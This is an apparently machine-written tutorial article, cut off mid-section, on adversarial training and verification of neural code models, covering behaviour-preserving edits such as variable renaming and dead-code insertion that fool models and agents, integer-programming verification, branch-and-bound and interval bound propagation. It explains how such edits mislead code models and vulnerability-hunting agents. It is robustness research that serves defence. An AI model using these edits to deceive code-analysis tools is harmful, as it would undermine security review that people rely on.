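# Adversarial training of neural code models: integer programming, bound propagation and data augmentation

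## Adversarial programs and training for the worst case

Adversarial training prepares a neural network for the inputs it handles worst by training it on both ordinary examples and versions of them altered to make it fail. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and then applied it to models of code, which are neural networks whose input or output is a program.

Code models complete half-written functions, summarize functions in a sentence, repair bugs and look for security holes. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) sort these models into three families in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*. Some are fairly small networks that learn a single task directly from code. Among them are code2vec and code2seq, which read a program through its syntax tree, the nested structure of statements and expressions that a compiler works with. Others, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5,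 learn general patterns from large collections of code before developers tune them to a task. The rest are general-purpose large language models. Much current work with code uses agents, programs that let a language model open files, run commands and try again over many turns.

### How a harmless edit misleads a model

All of these models share a weakness: rewriting a program without changing what it does can change the model's answer. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with code2seq, which predicts a Java method's name from its body. Code2seq correctly predicted the name of a method called indexOfTarget, but it predicted "search" after the researchers added logging statements, which print messages without affecting the computation.

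That mistake is mild, since looking for the index of a target is a kind of search, but others are worse. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes a method that sorts an array, which code2vec named "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. When the variable array was renamed to ttypes, code2vec named the method "contains", with a probability of 99.97%. When the original names were kept and an unused variable called upperhexdigits was added, it named the method "escape", with a probability of 100%. Both wrong names had higher probabilities than the right one, so a user could not have caught the errors by looking at the probabilities. An adversarial program is one that has been changed in a way that preserves its behaviour but makes the model's answer wrong.

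Names in ordinary code are good evidence of what the code does, so training rewards a model for relying on them. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether a description matched a piece of code. It was right 88.3% of the time with the original names, 79.7% with placeholders such as var0, and 67.9% with names borrowed from an unrelated function. In a control task, the model had to state a variable's type, which the surrounding code already settled, and changing the variable's name made no significant difference. The weakness therefore depends on the task and is largest where names would normally help.

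The problem persists in models newer than code2vec and GPT-4o-mini, despite increases in scale. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had agents search C and C++ projects for a known vulnerability and produce an input that triggers it. The researchers rewrote the projects using everyday refactoring, such as moving repeated code into a helper function. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex agent, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and 36.8% on the rewritten code. That drop is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only tasks that this agent could solve on the original code. But the average over nine pairings of model and agent software also fell, from 32.8% to 19.1%.

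### What counts as a small change to a program

A small change to an image is easy to define. An attacker shifts the brightness of each pixel by a tiny amount, so the picture looks the same to a person and its correct label doesn't change. Because these shifts can be arbitrarily fine, the attacker can easily use the gradient of the model's error to find ones that increase it.

Programs are discrete, so there is nothing between one variable name and another. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that code also has no counterpart to a change too faint for a human to see. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing `<` to `<=` adds one character and can introduce a bug, whereas renaming every variable may change most lines of a file without affecting how it runs.

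Work on code therefore replaces closeness with the requirement that edits preserve behaviour. These edits, called semantics-preserving transformations, change a program's text but not what it does. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides mostly about images, Mądry and Kolter call the choice of allowed perturbations an important question but set it aside. For programs, this question has to be answered first because nothing else determines what the attacker may do.

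*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions of a code base as equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same externally observable effects, and either both halt or both run forever. A transformation is semantics-preserving if applying it to any program, at any selection of the places where it fits, gives an equivalent program.

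Taken literally, this definition excludes the logging statements that misled code2seq, since printing a message is an observable effect. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count inserted print statements as semantics-preserving anyway. That seems reasonable for their purpose, because the method still finds the index of the target and its name still fits. Training requires the correct answer to stay the same after the edit, which is not quite the same as requiring unchanged behaviour. Asgari and colleagues mention edits that change an integer constant when the task is to infer types, which alter what the program computes but not its types. Conversely, renaming a variable preserves behaviour but would be an unfair test of a model that has to predict that variable's name.

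Across 45 studies, Asgari and colleagues counted 121 different transformations. The most common kinds are these:

| Kind of edit | Example | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming identifiers | `test_counter` becomes `var1` | 86.5% |
| Inserting dead code | a block under `if (false)` | 64.5% |
| Changing control flow | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop | 58% |
| Rewriting data | `8` becomes `2 * 4` | about half |
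| Small changes of syntax | `a += b` becomes `a = a + b` | 36% |
| Restructuring functions | a block moves into a new function | 24.5% |

Renaming and dead code probably rank highest in the table because they let an attacker add words from code with a different label. For example, the unused variable upperhexdigits adds vocabulary from escaping routines to a method that sorts.

Even simple edits can change what a program does. Swapping a + b for b + a is safe with numbers but can change the result with text, because the plus sign joins strings end to end. A rewritten Python loop may call the built-in function next, which the programmer may have redefined elsewhere in the project. Some programs inspect their own variables as they run, so even an assignment to an otherwise unused variable can alter the outcome. Mahmud and colleagues wrote safety conditions for 14 transformations and applied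 each one everywhere it fitted in three Python projects. All of the roughly 43,000 tests kept their outcome, which the researchers describe as evidence rather than proof. This care matters in training because a program changed by a faulty transformation keeps its old label, which may no longer be correct.

### Loss, margin and the min-max objective

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A loss L(w, x, y) measures how badly a model with weights w does on program x when the correct answer is y. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. At each of many small steps, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way.

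A classifier scores every label in a fixed list and picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of a wrong one, so a negative margin is an error. If a defect detector assigns a faulty program 3.1 for "faulty" and 1.0 for "sound", its margin is 2.1. With K labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, a margin of at least m guarantees a loss of at most log(1 + (K − 1)·e^(−m)), so a lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the loss. Models that write whole sentences or programs have a loss but no single margin of this kind.

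Now let S(x) be the set of allowed edits: the program x itself and every program that the chosen transformations can turn it into. The inner maximisation is the search for the member of S(x) that the model handles worst, with the weights held fixed:

max over x′ in S(x) of L(w, x′, y)

For a classifier with two labels, this is the same as looking for the lowest margin. Adversarial training then chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average, which gives the min-max objective:

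min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(w, x′, y) ]

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formula central to adversarial training for images, with S(x) containing small changes to the pixels. The formula is attractive because it states a goal that doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted the objective to programs, with S(x) containing every program an attacker can reach by a sequence of k transformations.

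Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the adversary moves second and can tailor the edit to the finished weights. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the notes that accompany Mądry and Kolter's slides, explains this order and how to train on such an objective. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient computed at the worst input, so each training step first finds that input and then updates the weights as usual. The theorem strictly requires the exact maximum, but an approximate one works in practice, and training seems to work better when the approximation is closer.

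An edit chosen to mislead a model can do more harm than a random one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the difference by inserting a single print statement into Java methods and scoring code2seq by F1, a measure of how well its predicted names match the true ones. F1 was 41.4 on the unaltered methods. It fell by 3.8 points when the print statement contained random text, and by 10.2 points when the text was chosen to raise the loss. Mahmud and colleagues rewrote repositories at random and saw agents' success at fixing bugs fall by up to 6.7 percentage points, with a significant drop in 6 of the 16 set-ups they tried. Because these edits were random, the results measure average harm, and a deliberate attacker could do more.

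However, finding the worst edit is hard. If a function has three parameters and the vocabulary holds 5,000 names, there are about 125 billion ways to rename them. Allowing sequences of edits multiplies the possibilities. Eight transformations give 32,768 sequences of length five, not counting the choice of names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the general problem, with sequences of any length, is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier.

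### Three ways to treat the inner maximisation

Kolter and Mądry's chapter distinguishes three responses to this difficulty: solving the problem exactly, bounding the worst-case loss from above, and bounding it from below with an attack.

If the exact lowest margin in S(x) is positive, no allowed edit changes the model's answer, and if it is negative, the solver has found an edit that does. The usual method for finding this margin is integer programming, which is optimisation where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The problem needs about one such variable for every hidden unit (an intermediate value that the network computes), and training would have to solve a new problem for every example on every pass through the data. The chapter dismisses this as impractical and leaves it out of the discussion of training.

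An upper bound on the loss comes from replacing the set of outputs the network can produce on S(x) with a larger, simpler set that contains them all. The worst point in the larger set is at least as bad as the real worst case. If the margin against every wrong label is positive even there, the model is proven correct on every allowed program. A negative margin is inconclusive, because it may come from a point that no allowed program produces.

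A concrete attack, by contrast, can prove that a model fails but not that it is robust. The attacker tries some of the allowed edits and keeps the most harmful. The result is a real program, so a negative margin on it is a real failure. If the search finds no failure, a better search still might. Even so, training against attacks can work well. In the chapter's demonstration on images of handwritten digits, an ordinary network got 71% of attacked images wrong, and a network trained on such attacks got 2.8% wrong. Several variations on the attack left that figure between 2.6% and 2.9%. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks that Kolter and Mądry tried.

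The guaranteed bound on the margin is at or below the true worst case, and the margin found by an attack is at or above it. If the bound for a program is −1.2 and the most harmful edit found so far leaves a margin of 0.9, the true worst case lies between those values, and it is still unknown whether the model is safe. A tighter bound or a stronger attack could settle the question.

None of these methods covers edits outside S(x). A model that is provably safe against renaming may still fail when somebody moves a few lines into a helper function. Zhu and colleagues found such a failure with Mongoose, a networking library. A programmer had made this kind of edit between two successive versions, and the agent that found the vulnerability in the first version missed it in the second.

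### A two-variable example

Real models turn each name into hundreds of numbers, too many to follow by hand. A toy classifier with two labels is enough to compare the methods.

Take a program with two variables that an attacker may rename. The model encodes the first name as a number a and the second as a number b, and each can be −1, 0 or 1. Each number stands for a whole group of names, so the two variables can share a value without sharing a name. The original names give a = 0 and b = 0. S(x) then amounts to nine cases, counting the original, and the margin in each is

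margin = 2.5 − 2·max(0, a + b − 1) − max(0, a − b)

Each max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common type of hidden unit that passes a positive number through and turns a negative one into zero. For the original names, the first unit receives −1 and the second receives 0, so both output zero. The margin is then 2.5, so the model classifies the original program correctly. The inner maximisation finds which of the nine cases has the lowest margin and whether that margin is below zero.

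## Finding the exact worst case by integer programming

Nine cases are few enough to work out by hand. The toy classifier has these margins:

| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = −1** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **a = 0** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **a = 1** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The lowest margin is 0.5, which occurs when a is 1 and b is either −1 or 1. Since this margin is above zero, no renaming changes the model's answer on this program.

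In real programs, the number of renamings grows roughly as V^n, where V is the vocabulary size and n is the number of variables, but integer programming can find the lowest margin without checking them all. It describes the network and the allowed edits with linear equations and inequalities, which a general-purpose solver then uses to search for the minimum. The full name is mixed-integer programming because some unknowns, such as the outputs of hidden units, don't have to be whole numbers.

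### Turning a network into constraints

Most of a ReLU network is already linear, because each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. The exception is the ReLU itself, y = max(0, x), whose graph bends at zero. Suppose that x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Four inequalities and one binary variable z, which must be 0 or 1, then reproduce the unit exactly:

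y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·z

y ≤ x − l·(1 − z)

The variable z switches between two cases. If z is 0, the constraints y ≤ u·z and y ≥ 0 force y = 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. If z is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x, so y ≥ x forces y = x, and y ≥ 0 then requires x ≥ 0. In each case, the remaining constraint holds automatically because x stays between l and u. So for any input, the only y that satisfies all four constraints is the one the network computes.

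Some units don't need a switch. If x can never be negative, the unit passes it on unchanged, and if x can never be positive, the unit always outputs zero. These units are called stable, and the number of them greatly affects how long the solver takes.

The choice of a name also requires binary variables. A model of code looks up each name in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the name. For a program variable with K candidate names, the encoding has binary variables p₁ to p_K and the constraint p₁ + … + p_K = 1, so exactly one of them is 1. The network receives the embedding p₁·e₁ + … + p_K·e_K, where e₁ to e_K are the fixed embeddings of the candidate names. Every occurrence of the program variable uses the same p's, so the renaming is consistent. If another variable has choices q₁ to q_K, the constraints p_k + q_k ≤ 1 prevent the two from taking the same name.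 The earlier example of three parameters and 5,000 names requires only 15,000 binary variables to cover its 125 billion renamings.

In the toy example, let s be the output of the unit that receives a + b − 1, and d the output of the unit that receives a − b. Their inputs range from −3 to 1 and from −2 to 2. The whole problem is to minimise 2.5 − 2s − d under these constraints:

| Part of the problem | Constraints |
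|---|---|
| Name behind a | a = p₁ − p₋₁, with p₋₁ + p₀ + p₁ = 1 |
| Name behind b | b = q₁ − q₋₁, with q₋₁ + q₀ + q₁ = 1 |
| Unit with output s | s ≥ 0, s ≥ a + b − 1, s ≤ z, s ≤ a + b − 1 + 3(1 − z) |
| Unit with output d | d ≥ 0, d ≥ a − b, d ≤ 2t, d ≤ a − b + 2(1 − t) |
| Binary variables | every p and q, and the switches z and t |

### How a solver searches

A solver usually begins by letting every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its minimum can't be higher than the true one because it still allows all nine real cases. Here the relaxed minimum is −0.5. The solver can reach it with a = 1, b = −1 and the switch z at 0.5, because the constraints then allow s to be 0.5, although the real unit outputs 0. In the real network z can only be 0 or 1, so this result doesn't show whether any real case has a negative margin.

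The solver next splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. Splitting on the value of b works well here:

- If b = −1, then a + b − 1 is never positive, so s is 0. The other unit outputs at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5.
- If b = 0, then s is again 0 and d is at most 1, so the margin is at least 1.5.
- If b = 1, then s is at most 1 and d is 0, so the margin is at least 0.5.

These three bounds prove that the margin never falls below 0.5. Running the model once with a = 1 and b = −1 gives exactly 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5 and the search ends. This method, called branch-and-bound, saves work by discarding any part of the problem whose bound shows it can't contain anything worse than the worst case found so far. If we only need to know whether the model is safe, we can discard any part with a positive bound. But loose bounds force more splits, and at worst the number of parts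 doubles with every binary variable.

In *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques*, a lecture on using such solvers for neural networks, Kronqvist (2024) says this basic encoding works comfortably for networks of up to a few hundred units. The relaxation is weaker in larger and deeper networks, so the solver has to split more often.

### Exact results for image classifiers

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied the method well beyond that range. They used the four-inequality encoding of the ReLU and added a presolve step, which tightens the limits l and u before the main search. For each unit, this step first computes rough limits with fast interval arithmetic. If these are not enough to show that the unit is stable, it solves linear programs, which take longer but give tighter limits.

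With these improvements, they computed the exact error rate under attack for classifiers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In one test, an attacker could shift each pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. For a network with 4,804 ReLUs, the solver found that 4.38% of the test images could be changed within this limit so that the network misclassified them, and it proved that the rest could not. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

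They repeated this for larger perturbations, using networks of the same design trained to resist them. The results show how far an attack and a guaranteed bound can be from the truth:

| Largest pixel shift | Errors found by a strong attack | Exact error rate | Best earlier guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
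| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The attack missed few of the images it could have broken at the smallest shift, and about a fifth of them at the largest. Without the exact figure, a reader could not tell whether the attack or the guarantee was closer to it.

The number of units was a poor predictor of solving time. In the 4,804-unit network, trained to have good guaranteed bounds, 121 units per image were possibly unstable on average, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. A network of the same design, trained on adversarial examples instead, had 546 such units and took 136 seconds, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. Tjeng and colleagues also ran the solver on a network with 107,496 units, which classifies small colour photographs, and it timed out on only 0.31% of them. That network was easy to analyse partly because of how it was trained, but it misclassified 73% of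 unaltered photographs.

### How far exact verifiers reach now

Integer programming has since become a supporting tool. The best current verifiers use branch-and-bound, but they compute bounds by passing linear limits through the network on a graphics processor, which is much faster than calling a general-purpose solver. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which works this way and uses integer programming only for smaller networks, won the field's annual competition that year. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

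A score of 94% makes the problem look closer to solved than it is, because the teams choose the main track's benchmarks by vote, and the proposers often shape the networks to suit the tools. Many of the problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that tried an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, settled 1,551 problems, or 46%.

The harder benchmarks show the limits more clearly. One set uses six image classifiers built with certified training, which optimizes a network's guaranteed bounds and should make it easier to verify. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 test images across these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, using almost 35 days of computing on those runs alone, and the timeout rate reached 14% for one network.

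Size alone is not always a barrier. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although in some of its 18 problems the attacker may change only one pixel. The competition's transformers, the type of network used in most current code models, are much smaller. Two of them classify images and have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers. They also use a simpler component in place of the usual layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

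None of the competition's 30 benchmarks contains a model that reads source code. The closest text benchmark is safeNLP, which tests sentence classifiers, for example on questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its proposers reword each sentence in many ways, turn the versions into embeddings, and draw the smallest box around them. The verifier must show that a network with 128 hidden units gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the much larger language model that produces the embeddings. It also may not cover a rewording that the proposers didn't generate, because its embedding could fall outside the box.

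*FocusBranch* (2026) studies image attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, which resemble changing a few names in a program. Its branch-and-bound search verified 99.8% of the candidate images when the attacker could change three pixels and 98.8% when the attacker could change four. The overall rate for three to six pixels was 87.8%, so the rate for five and six was considerably lower. The paper tested its largest network only with three pixels because the bounds were already so loose that the method relied heavily on integer programming.

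Even a completed proof is exact only for real-number arithmetic, and computers round numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The difference matters only when the margin is very close to zero.

### Exact solvers in training

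All of these tools check a finished network. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* does not solve the problem exactly during training because solving so many integer programs would take too long. At the speeds Tjeng and colleagues reported, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 59 hours on their machine at 3.5 seconds per image, and 94 days at 136 seconds. Newer verifiers are faster, but each change to the weights would still make the previous answers out of date.

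One compromise is to solve only a few of the integer programs. Kronqvist considers it infeasible to find many adversarial examples this way, so he fine-tunes a trained network on just 10 to 50 of them. The exact solver runs before the fine-tuning rather than inside a training loop. Adding so few images to a training set of 60,000 would have almost no effect, so he looks for the smallest change to the weights that corrects the network's answers on the adversarial examples without raising its loss on the training data. He reports that even a rough solution makes the network significantly more robust.

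Branch-and-bound has been used during training for small control networks. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) trains controllers together with a function that certifies their stability, i.e. that the controlled system settles into the desired state. The guarantee has to cover a whole region of possible states, over which a single bound is extremely loose, so the method splits the region during training and lowers guaranteed bounds on the pieces. It also searches for concrete violations, which quickly removes most failures, while the certified part of the training makes the network verifiable. α,β-CROWN checks the result after training.

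This still does not solve the inner maximisation exactly at every step, since training needs only bounds that are tight enough to be useful. The networks are also tiny compared with code models. The 2026 competition includes a drone controller trained with this technique, and Ladner and colleagues list it as having six inputs and 275 parameters. Splitting a region works well in six dimensions, but a program's embeddings have thousands.

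In their training method for code, Pavol Bielik and Martin Vechev use an integer linear program to choose which edges of a program's graph the model receives, so that it depends on less of the program. They look for harmful edits separately, with a greedy search, so the method does not train against the exact worst case.

### What changes for models of code

Renaming fits the integer-programming framework well. Tjeng and colleagues require the set of allowed inputs to be a union of shapes with flat sides. A finite list of embeddings qualifies because each embedding is a single point, which counts as such a shape. The difficulties come from the models and from how far a renaming moves the input.

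Most code models are not piecewise linear, meaning no finite set of linear pieces describes them exactly. Transformers use attention, which sets how much each part of the input influences each other part. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, whereas a linear constraint can only multiply an unknown by a fixed number. It then applies softmax, which uses exponentials and division to turn scores into positive weights that add up to one. Code2vec and code2seq also use attention. A softmax at the end of a classifier can be left out, because the margin is computed from the scores that go into it, but the softmaxes inside the network can't.

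A solver can replace these operations with straight-line approximations, but it then gives the exact answer for a different network. If the approximation error has guaranteed limits, the result is a bound on the original network's worst case. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can handle attention directly by splitting the ranges of its inputs and bounding each piece, as they do for the small transformers in the competition.

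Code models are also much larger than those transformers. CodeBERT has 12 layers, each with 3,072 hidden units in its feed-forward part, and applies them separately to up to 512 tokens. An input of that length requires almost 19 million nonlinear units, before counting attention, which is about 175 times as many as in the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues analysed.

Stable units made that network manageable, but they are probably rarer under renaming. A small change in brightness leaves most units on the same side of zero, while a new name replaces one embedding with another that may be far away. Tjeng and colleagues measured a similar effect when they computed the limits l and u for every possible image instead of for the small neighbourhood of one image, which raised the average time for the main search from 0.08 to 56 seconds. The relaxed problem for renaming is also loose because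 it allows blends, such as half of "count" and half of "buffer", that don't correspond to any actual name.

### What the hardness theorem covers

These obstacles concern particular models and solvers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove a more general result, that finding the worst sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard, but their proof shows that this does not rule out exact solutions for code altogether.

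It starts from a problem about finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. An automaton accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. The problem is to decide, given m automata with at most n states each, whether there is a string that they all accept. Dexter Kozen showed in 1977 that this problem is PSPACE-hard.

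The proof turns the automata into a program with m variables, each set to the starting state of one automaton. An edit takes a symbol and replaces each variable's value with the state its automaton enters after reading that symbol, so a sequence of edits represents a string. The loss is 1 if every variable holds an accepting state and 0 otherwise, so the attacker can raise it to 1 exactly when all the automata accept some common string. Another edit does nothing, so shorter strings can be padded to a fixed number of edits.

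The sequence of edits may have to be very long. Suppose one automaton cycles through three states and accepts strings whose length leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Another cycles through four states and accepts strings whose length leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The shortest string that both accept has 11 symbols, so the attacker needs 11 edits to a program with two variables. In general, the proof allows n^m edits for m automata with n states each, which is ten billion for ten automata with ten states each.

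Real attacks differ greatly from the one in the proof. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments use sequences of one or five edits. The edit in the proof is also artificial, since it changes the values that a program assigns, which would alter the behaviour of any program that later used them. The loss is a yes-or-no function built for the proof rather than the loss of a trained network. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, the theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every set of transformations and every length of sequence, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to find the worst renaming for a particular model.

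If the attacker can rename any number of variables once, the problem is easier than the theorem suggests, but it is still NP-complete, like the corresponding problem for images. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed renaming by running the model on it. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because renaming can be used to solve logical formulas. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, encodes such formulas as small ReLU networks, and the same idea works with names. If each variable has one name that stands for true and another that stands for false, finding a harmful renaming means finding values that make the formula true.

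Brute force can find the exact worst case when only one or two variables are renamed. Trying 5,000 names for one variable takes 5,000 runs of the model. This also works for models with attention and softmax, because the network doesn't have to be encoded as an integer program. Two variables take about 25 million runs, or roughly seven hours per program at 1,000 runs a second. That may be acceptable for auditing a small model on a few important programs, but training would have to repeat the search for every program each time the weights changed.

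## Bounding the worst case by interval propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number inside a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Each layer's ranges are computed from those of the previous layer, so one pass from input to output gives a lower bound on the margin. This bound is often far too pessimistic, but computing it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, which makes it practical at every training step. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used IBP to train image classifiers with robustness guarantees in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018).

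### From input ranges to a loss

The calculation starts with a range for each input. If an attacker can shift each pixel of an image by up to ε, a pixel with value x has a range from x − ε to x + ε. It is convenient to describe a range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the rule for a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants c:

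μ′ = Wμ + c

r′ = |W|·r

Here |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius ignores signs because each input can move in whichever direction pushes the output further from its centre. For example, if a unit computes 3x − 2y, with x between 0 and 2 and y between 1 and 3, its output has centre 3·1 − 2·2 = −1 and radius 3·1 + 2·1 = 5, so it lies between −6 and 4.

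A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the input range gives the output range. The range from −6 to 4 becomes 0 to 4, which has centre 2 and radius 2. The next layer takes this centre and radius as input.

At the output, each label has a range of possible scores. The correct label's lowest score minus wrong label j's highest score is a lower bound m_j on the margin between them. If the correct label scores at least 2 and label j at most 1.5, m_j is 0.5, so label j can't win. The code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* computes a tighter bound by subtracting one label's final weights from the other's before it computes the range. The bound is tighter because both scores depend on the same hidden units and can't vary independently.

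Putting these bounds into the cross-entropy formula gives the IBP loss:

IBP loss = log(1 + sum over wrong labels j of e^(−m_j))

This loss is at least as high as the loss after any allowed edit, and it has a gradient, so ordinary training software can minimise it.

### The two-variable example

In the toy classifier, a and b each lie between −1 and 1, so both have centre 0 and radius 1. The two hidden units then have these ranges:

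| Input to the unit | Centre | Radius | Range | Range after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| a − b | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The margin is 2.5 − 2s − d, where s and d are the outputs of the two units. IBP therefore guarantees only a margin of at least 2.5 − 2·1 − 2 = −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the model is safe, but IBP can't prove it.

Each range in the table is exact. The output s reaches 1 when a and b are both 1, and d reaches 2 when a is 1 and b is −1. The slack comes from assuming that s and d reach these values together, which would require b to be both 1 and −1. IBP stores two limits for each unit but doesn't record which inputs produce them, so it can't exclude this combination. In a deeper network, such impossible combinations widen the ranges that enter the next layer, and the error builds up.

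The ranges for a and b also include values, such as 0.3, that don't correspond to any name. This doesn't loosen the bound here, because the lowest margin anywhere in the square of values is still 0.5.

### A tighter bound for each ReLU

A bound can exclude the contradiction if it keeps track of how each unit depends on its inputs. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, do this with straight lines. For a ReLU whose input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x from the integer program still apply, and a single line replaces the two that contain the switch z:

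y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against x, these inequalities enclose a triangle whose top edge joins the points on the ReLU at x = l and x = u. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between those points. Letting z take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same region.

For the toy classifier, the top edges give s ≤ (a + b + 2)/4 and d ≤ (a − b + 2)/2. Substituting them into the margin gives

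margin ≥ 2.5 − (a + b + 2)/2 − (a − b + 2)/2 = 0.5 − a

The variable b cancels, so the bound no longer depends on b having two values at once. The bound's lowest value is −0.5, when a is 1, which matches the relaxed integer program. The remaining slack comes from the gap between the triangle's top edge and the ReLU. For example, when a and b are both 1, d is actually 0, but the triangle allows it to be 1.

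| Method | Lowest margin | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Exact calculation | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In a full network, finding the lowest margin that the triangles allow means solving a linear program for every example and every wrong label, which Wong and Kolter consider too slow for training. They instead use the dual, a related maximisation problem in which every permitted solution, not only the best one, gives a valid lower bound on the margin. They choose a solution that can be computed with one backward pass through a slightly modified network. With this method they trained an MNIST classifier whose error rate is provably at most 5.8% when an attacker can shift each pixel by up to 0.1.

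### Training on the bound

Certified training, which minimises a bound such as the IBP loss, can both tighten the bound and make the network more robust. In the toy classifier, halving the weights on s and d changes the margin to 2.5 − s − 0.5d. The IBP bound rises from −1.5 to 0.5, which proves the model safe, and the true minimum rises from 0.5 to 1.5. However, names now influence the answer half as much, which could cause mistakes on programs where the names are good evidence.

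Training usually fails if it begins with the full range of perturbations. In the MNIST demonstration in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network trained from the start with shifts of up to 0.1 gives all ten digits equal probability and never recovers. This is probably because an untrained network's ranges grow very wide from layer to layer, and the quickest way to narrow them is to make the output the same for every image. The loss is then log 10, about 2.3, for any perturbation.

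The demonstration therefore raises the permitted shift in stages over 25 passes through the data. The shift starts at zero, reaches 0.01 on the fourth pass and 0.05 on the sixth, and stays at 0.1 for the last 15. The jump to 0.05 raised the error on unaltered test images from 2.3% to 16.2%, but four passes later the error had fallen to 5.7%. Over the same five passes, the guaranteed upper limit on errors at a shift of 0.1 fell from 100% to 17%.

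The finished network can be compared with the one that the same chapter trained on attacks. The two differ slightly in layout, but both faced the same 40-step attack, with shifts of up to 0.1:

| Training | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack | IBP limit on error under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks | 0.85% | 2.86% | 100% |
| On the IBP bound | 5.15% | 7.79% | 9.67% |

For the network trained on attacks, the IBP bound can't rule out an error on any image unless the permitted shift is below 0.001. At 0.0001, a thousandth of the shift used in training, the bound on the error rate is 2.61%. This doesn't mean that the network is fragile, because its training did nothing to encourage weights that keep the ranges narrow, and the ranges become far wider than the outputs that real images can produce.

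For the network trained on the bound, the true worst-case error must lie between 7.79% and 9.67%. The network trained on attacks is better on everything the demonstration could measure, but it has no guarantee. Getting a guarantee here means accepting more errors on ordinary images, although careful tuning removes most of the extra errors on MNIST. At the same shift, Melis and colleagues list a result for plain IBP training with 98.87% accuracy on unaltered images and proofs for 98.26%.

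### From pixels to words

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works on ranges, but word embeddings are separate points, so it needs a region that contains all the points. Two papers from 2019 describe ways to build such a region for text classifiers.

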